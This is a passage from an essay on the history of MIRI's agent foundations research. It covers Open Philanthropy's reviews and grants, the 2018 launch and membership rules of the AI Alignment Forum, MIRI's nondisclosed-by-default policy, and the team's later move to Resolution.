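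They judged the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy compared the five results to what an intelligent graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years. Its advisers agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 after considering about $1.5 million a year for two years. MIRI (2016) acknowledged that the grant was not a full endorsement.

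The reviews are more mixed than this verdict. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) includes high praise for a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, which used a proof-checking program to build a tower of systems that can each reason about the next. The outside reviewer estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project. An internal reviewer also found the work impressive but doubted that it mattered for safety, because real AI systems would probably rely on rules of thumb rather than proofs.

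A paper on making probabilities respect logical relations did worse. One professor thought MIRI's researchers were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities", and could not see why the properties they had chosen were the right ones. The professor also pointed out that the algorithm was hopelessly slow. An internal reviewer wanted to know how a system behaves when it has to stop computing and act, but the paper only describes what happens in the long run.

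In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, Soares (2016) concedes that the paper on logical relations lacked natural examples and that a proof in another paper was "a bit lax". Soares also agrees that neither paper was very compelling alone, but says they mattered because the attempt to combine their methods had led to logical induction. No outside reviewer had seen that result, because MIRI had not yet written it up and had asked for confidentiality.

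On speed, Soares replied that the older ideal methods can't be computed at all, so even an algorithm too slow to use was progress. Soares traced most of the remaining disagreement to two questions: how hard it is to align a very capable system without understanding the principles of its reasoning, and whether basic research can change what kind of AI gets built first. Soares's answers to both were more favourable to MIRI's kind of work than those of Open Philanthropy's advisers.

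MIRI had also predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they had too little time to discuss the work with its authors. If so, the poor reviews are weak evidence against the research, but outsiders also have hardly any way to tell whether the research is good. Some donors thought the comparison with a graduate student was unfair, and one who found it harsh still worried about how little MIRI had produced.

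Open Philanthropy (2017) gave MIRI a much larger grant the next year, $3.75 million over three years, largely because logical induction had impressed one reviewer.

At the end of 2017, a donor who compared AI safety charities every year asked MIRI for its main achievements. MIRI pointed to a lot of work on the forum, especially three posts that posed and solved a problem about agents that can stably model each other. The donor thought that hardly anyone would do research like MIRI's unless they were worried about AI, and that few worried people outside MIRI would do it either. This was a reason to fund MIRI, but it also suggests that the forum had not built much of a community outside MIRI by then.

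The donor found the forum posts interesting but did not give MIRI credit for them, because they looked like unfinished work and outsiders could not easily judge them. Judged by published papers alone, 2017 looked like a weak year for MIRI, partly because it had planned to spend less time writing papers that year. Soares considered the time spent on write-ups one of MIRI's main mistakes of 2016.

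## The replacement by the AI Alignment Forum in 2018

By 2018, parts of the design of MIRI's forum made it difficult to maintain, and new researchers found it hard to join. MIRI and the LessWrong team discussed for several months whether to rebuild it on LessWrong's software. According to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* page, the LessWrong team announced a beta version of the new site on 10 July 2018.

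The team also wanted the new forum to get researchers with different approaches to alignment talking to each other. Agent foundations had become one approach among several, and OpenAI, DeepMind and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley all had people working on alignment. The new forum welcomed anything a researcher might bring up with a colleague in the lab, whereas the old one had accepted posts on machine learning only if they applied it directly to MIRI's kind of problem.

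The team asked people it had invited to the beta what they wanted to read, and 34 replied. They rated how often they wanted to see each kind of post, from 1 (once a year) to 5 (a third of all posts). Theoretical work typical of MIRI or CHAI averaged 4.4, machine learning work typical of OpenAI or DeepMind averaged 4.2, and ordinary forecasting of advanced AI averaged 2.2.

### How a newcomer's comment reached the forum

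On the old forum, a newcomer's comment stayed hidden until members had Liked it. On the new one, the comment appeared immediately, but on LessWrong. The AI Alignment Forum's launch FAQ describes the system, which works as follows:

1. When a member posts or comments on the AI Alignment Forum, the software copies the contribution to LessWrong.
2. Anyone with a LessWrong account can comment on the copy. On the AI Alignment Forum itself, only members can.
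3. A member who likes a LessWrong comment or post can promote it to the AI Alignment Forum. During the beta, only administrators could do this.
4. The author of a promoted contribution can answer members' comments on it and vote on the forum's content.
5. Each user has two scores, or "karma". One combines votes from both sites, and the other counts only votes from the AI Alignment Forum. LessWrong shows both, but the AI Alignment Forum shows only its own.

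Suppose a graduate student reads a post about logical counterfactuals on LessWrong and points out a gap in one of its proofs. Everyone can see the comment immediately, and a dozen readers upvote it, which raises the student's ordinary karma but has no effect on the AI Alignment Forum. The next day a member of the Forum reads the comment and promotes it. The comment now appears on both sites, members' votes begin to earn the student a second score, and the student can reply when the post's author answers.

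If members keep promoting and upvoting the student's comments, the software recommends the student to the moderators as a possible member, as Oliver Habryka, LessWrong's lead developer, explained in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*. If no member notices the first comment, it stays on LessWrong, where other readers can still discuss it. On the old forum, only members would have seen it.

Membership was meant to be hard to get. The FAQ gave a figure of 50 to 100 members, about as many people as the team thought were working in the field, and said the number would grow "rarely and slowly". The team planned to let one moderator from each of CHAI, DeepMind, OpenAI and MIRI invite people.

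### Objections during the beta

One LessWrong user hated the more explicit ranking of users, with special tags and votes only for people the moderators had approved, and asked the team to "at least hide our lack of worth from us". But the user liked the idea of LessWrong as a collection of specialised forums. Another user wanted to let every reader choose whose votes to count, which would make the AI Alignment Forum one of many possible views of LessWrong.

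An administrator later defended the closed membership more fully in reply to *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*. The administrator said that nearly all the researchers the team consulted when setting up the forum had refused to take part in an open one because the quality of open forums is so low, and that the filter was almost all of the site's value to them.

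Other readers complained that too many posts had arrived at once. Participants in MIRI's summer fellows programme had spent a day writing up their ideas and posting them. The same exercise had produced about two posts the year before, so the organisers hadn't expected many. Readers said the posts would get more attention if the fellows spread them out. The organisers agreed, but they had also wanted the fellows to comment on each other's posts, which happened less than they had hoped.

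The most detailed complaints came from a user who wrote long mathematical posts using LaTeX, a language for typesetting formulas. On the old forum, a post was plain text with the formulas between dollar signs, so the user could write it in a separate program, paste it in, and later reuse large parts of it in a paper. The new editor turned each formula into a separate object. If the user copied a formula and then edited the copy, the original changed too, but this showed only after saving. Search didn't work inside formulas.

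Habryka answered many of these reports individually. The main fix was to add LaTeX to the site's other, plain-text editor. By the launch, users could paste formulas into it again.

### The launch

The AI Alignment Forum launched on 29 October 2018 with three series of introductory posts, which came out at about one post a day. *Embedded Agency*, by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, was the only one about agent foundations and covered the problems of an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. Rohin Shah of CHAI wrote and compiled *Value Learning*, and Paul Christiano wrote *Iterated Amplification*, about a way to train AI systems on tasks too hard for a person to judge unaided.

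The team wanted these series to bring new people into the field. But one reader, who became interested in alignment in late 2021, started with *Embedded Agency* because it was at the top of the forum's reading list, and found it a confusing introduction. Another reader pointed out that the list had nothing on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network. An administrator agreed that the list needed updating.

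The team worked with MIRI to import everything from the old forum and to forward its web addresses to the new site, so links to the old posts would still work. The old forum had been open to outside contributors since March 2015, more than three and a half years before the launch, and had existed privately before that. Habryka understated this in the launch post, writing that MIRI had built and maintained the forum "for the past two years".

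### MIRI stops publishing most of its results

Less than a month after the launch, MIRI explained that it would keep most of its new results to itself. MIRI wrote in its review of 2017 that it had increasingly held results back since early that year. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) called the policy "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that a result stays inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decides to release it, usually because they expect a specific benefit to safety.

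Soares was worried that a good theory of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI, and compared two kinds of mathematics. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with an upper and a lower bound, so that a programmer knows how large the error can be. It makes calculations more reliable but no faster. Soares thought that if MIRI's results were like this, it should publish them widely. By contrast, researchers relied heavily on probability theory in developing machine learning, even though a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking much about it. Soares thought it was very hard to know in advance which kind a result would be.

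This danger is smaller if advanced AI is close, because MIRI's ideas would have little time to influence how people build it. Soares acknowledged this, but MIRI's staff disagreed about how close it was, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if advanced AI arrived soon.

Some researchers also noticed that the worry made them avoid ideas whose consequences they had not yet checked. They reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone agreed to keep the discussion private. These are only the researchers' own impressions, but they explain why MIRI made secrecy the default instead of deciding case by case. The default allowed researchers to have an idea before worrying about its safety.

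Soares also wanted to save time. MIRI was trying to become less confused about basic concepts, and explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders took a lot of work. Similarly, Michael Faraday recorded his discoveries about electromagnetism in hundreds of pages of notes, and most scientists could wait until James Clerk Maxwell condensed them into a few equations. Soares often met people who had read MIRI's papers and badly misunderstood the reasons for the research, and he concluded that these readers were not getting much from it anyway. But this could equally be a reason to explain the research better, and Soares admitted that MIRI's senior staff had never been particularly good at that.

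### What the policy meant for outsiders

MIRI still took some part in public discussion. The secrecy applied mostly to a newer line of research, which used software experiments to study the same kinds of confusion. Garrabrant and Demski had just published *Embedded Agency* when Soares announced the policy, and MIRI's *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018) listed several new public posts on decision theory and corrigibility.

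It was harder to know what MIRI had already solved. Soares mentioned finding a solution to the original version of one of the agenda's problems about self-trust, in which an agent must approve successors that reason as it does. He said the paper would be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually." Outsiders working on the problem knew a solution existed but couldn't read it or build on it.

Soares expected the policy to make it harder to find and assess new researchers, get useful criticism from people elsewhere, and raise money. He also expected it to slow down outsiders who might have used MIRI's results. He called the loss of collaboration with them "a real cost and not worth dismissing", but could only suggest that they get in touch or consider joining MIRI. Three outside contributors to MIRI's research, Demski, Sam Eisenstat and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, had already joined its staff in 2017.

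The policy also reversed one aim of MIRIx, which was to get more people thinking about MIRI's problems. Soares wrote that MIRI was not trying to build the field at all, because so many others were, and that its time was better spent on research.

The prediction about money was partly right. A reader of MIRI's 2025 fundraising appeal asked for a list of the organization's outputs and its budget for the last several years, and argued that withholding most of its work was a poor way to raise money from the public.

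### How the AI Alignment Forum runs now

The forum's approach to membership also caused trouble. In *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum*, an administrator admitted that for a time nobody was adding users or promoting comments. The administrator later reviewed old applications and approved three or four people. One of them asked why, and learned that people usually got in by writing good comments on LessWrong, doing work the administrator recognised, or attending the right event.

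A doctoral student in interpretability wrote *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* after applying for membership twice in 2020 and hearing nothing. The student had co-written a post on the forum but could not answer the comments on it. The administrator who replied said this was a bug and promised to fix it. The team did not answer applications, and only consulted them when it next decided whom to invite. Members can promote other people's work, so the team treated them more like curators than authors and invited only people it trusted.

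The student also disliked having to go through LessWrong, and didn't want a review of academic research to appear only on a site known for discussing rationality. MIRI had built a separate forum in 2015 partly because visiting academics had the same reaction. The administrator considered the concern valid but thought a separate site would probably have failed. It is hard to get people to check several sites regularly, earlier alignment forums had usually attracted too few participants, and many of the researchers the team most wanted were already reading LessWrong.

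The student wanted a way to ask for a promotion and a reason if the answer was no. Since August 2021 the forum has offered both. According to the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, a non-member can submit a post or comment directly. It appears on LessWrong straight away, and the administrators decide within three days whether to accept it on the forum. If they reject it, they give at least one sentence of explanation.

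Full membership is still hard to get. The FAQ gives the same figure as in 2018, 50 to 100 members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough to qualify. The administrators are likely to offer membership only after several existing members are excited about a person's work. An independent board with representatives from the main alignment organisations oversees major decisions.

By August 2021, several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments. That is roughly two posts a day, about five times the old forum's rate in 2015, although the new forum covered a wider range of research.

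Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong, now runs the forum and depends on donations. In its appeal for 2026, it said it needed about $2 million to keep all its projects going and expected to shut down if it raised less than $1.4 million. It also reported that the amount of new content people posted to LessWrong had more than tripled in 2025, and that much of it broke the site's rules on AI-generated text. This also makes the forum's work harder, because its members look for newcomers on LessWrong.

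### The agent foundations team after MIRI

In June 2024 MIRI (2024) announced that Garrabrant and the rest of its agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month to work independently. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky had originally sponsored the team, but AI was advancing quickly and they had become increasingly pessimistic that this kind of research would produce significant results in time. MIRI considered giving the team a different focus, or making it an independent group that used MIRI's legal and financial status but had its own restricted funds, but decided that a full separation made the most sense.

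Some readers were puzzled by MIRI's decision to stop supporting agent foundations research. MIRI was now campaigning for a halt to the development of advanced AI, and one reader argued that a halt is useful only if researchers do something with the extra time. A MIRI employee replied that the leadership did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, but was still glad that the research existed. Another reader at first thought the decision was a serious mistake, but after talking to the team concluded that the team would be better off with its own organisation, which could raise money and set its own agenda.

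No such organisation appeared quickly. Demski had spent much of the first half of 2024 on the discussions that led to the decision, and then on looking for jobs and grants. In August, after more than a month without a job, Demski asked readers for donations. A new network applied for money on behalf of several former team members but received relatively little.

In 2026 Demski, Garrabrant and Eisenstat joined Jeremy Gillen and Kaarel Hänni in a new agent foundations team at Resolution, a large nonprofit for alignment research. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Timaeus, a smaller research group, founded Resolution under the name Sequent. It plans to combine theory with experiments and to use AI for much of the research. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of the grant is certain and the other $52 million depends on hiring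 and computing needs. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had earlier funded MIRI. The grant covers all of Resolution's research, including the work of the agent foundations team.

In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen writes that the team will continue in the spirit of MIRI's. Its first projects are on how minds form concepts, on trust and legitimacy, and on better foundations for game theory. Gillen shares some of MIRI's pessimism, writing that the work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon and that delaying superintelligence is generally a higher priority than technical research. The team hopes AI will speed up its work. But Gillen had worried that Resolution's research on automation might also make AI more capable, and says joining does not mean endorsing everything else Resolution does.

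Unlike MIRI in 2018, Resolution plans to publish openly by default, after checking whether a result could be dangerous. It doesn't currently plan to recruit people who still need a lot of mentoring, and worries that hiring so many experienced researchers could leave those people fewer opportunities elsewhere. Gillen's team will also start with experienced researchers, but plans to take on interns and junior researchers later.
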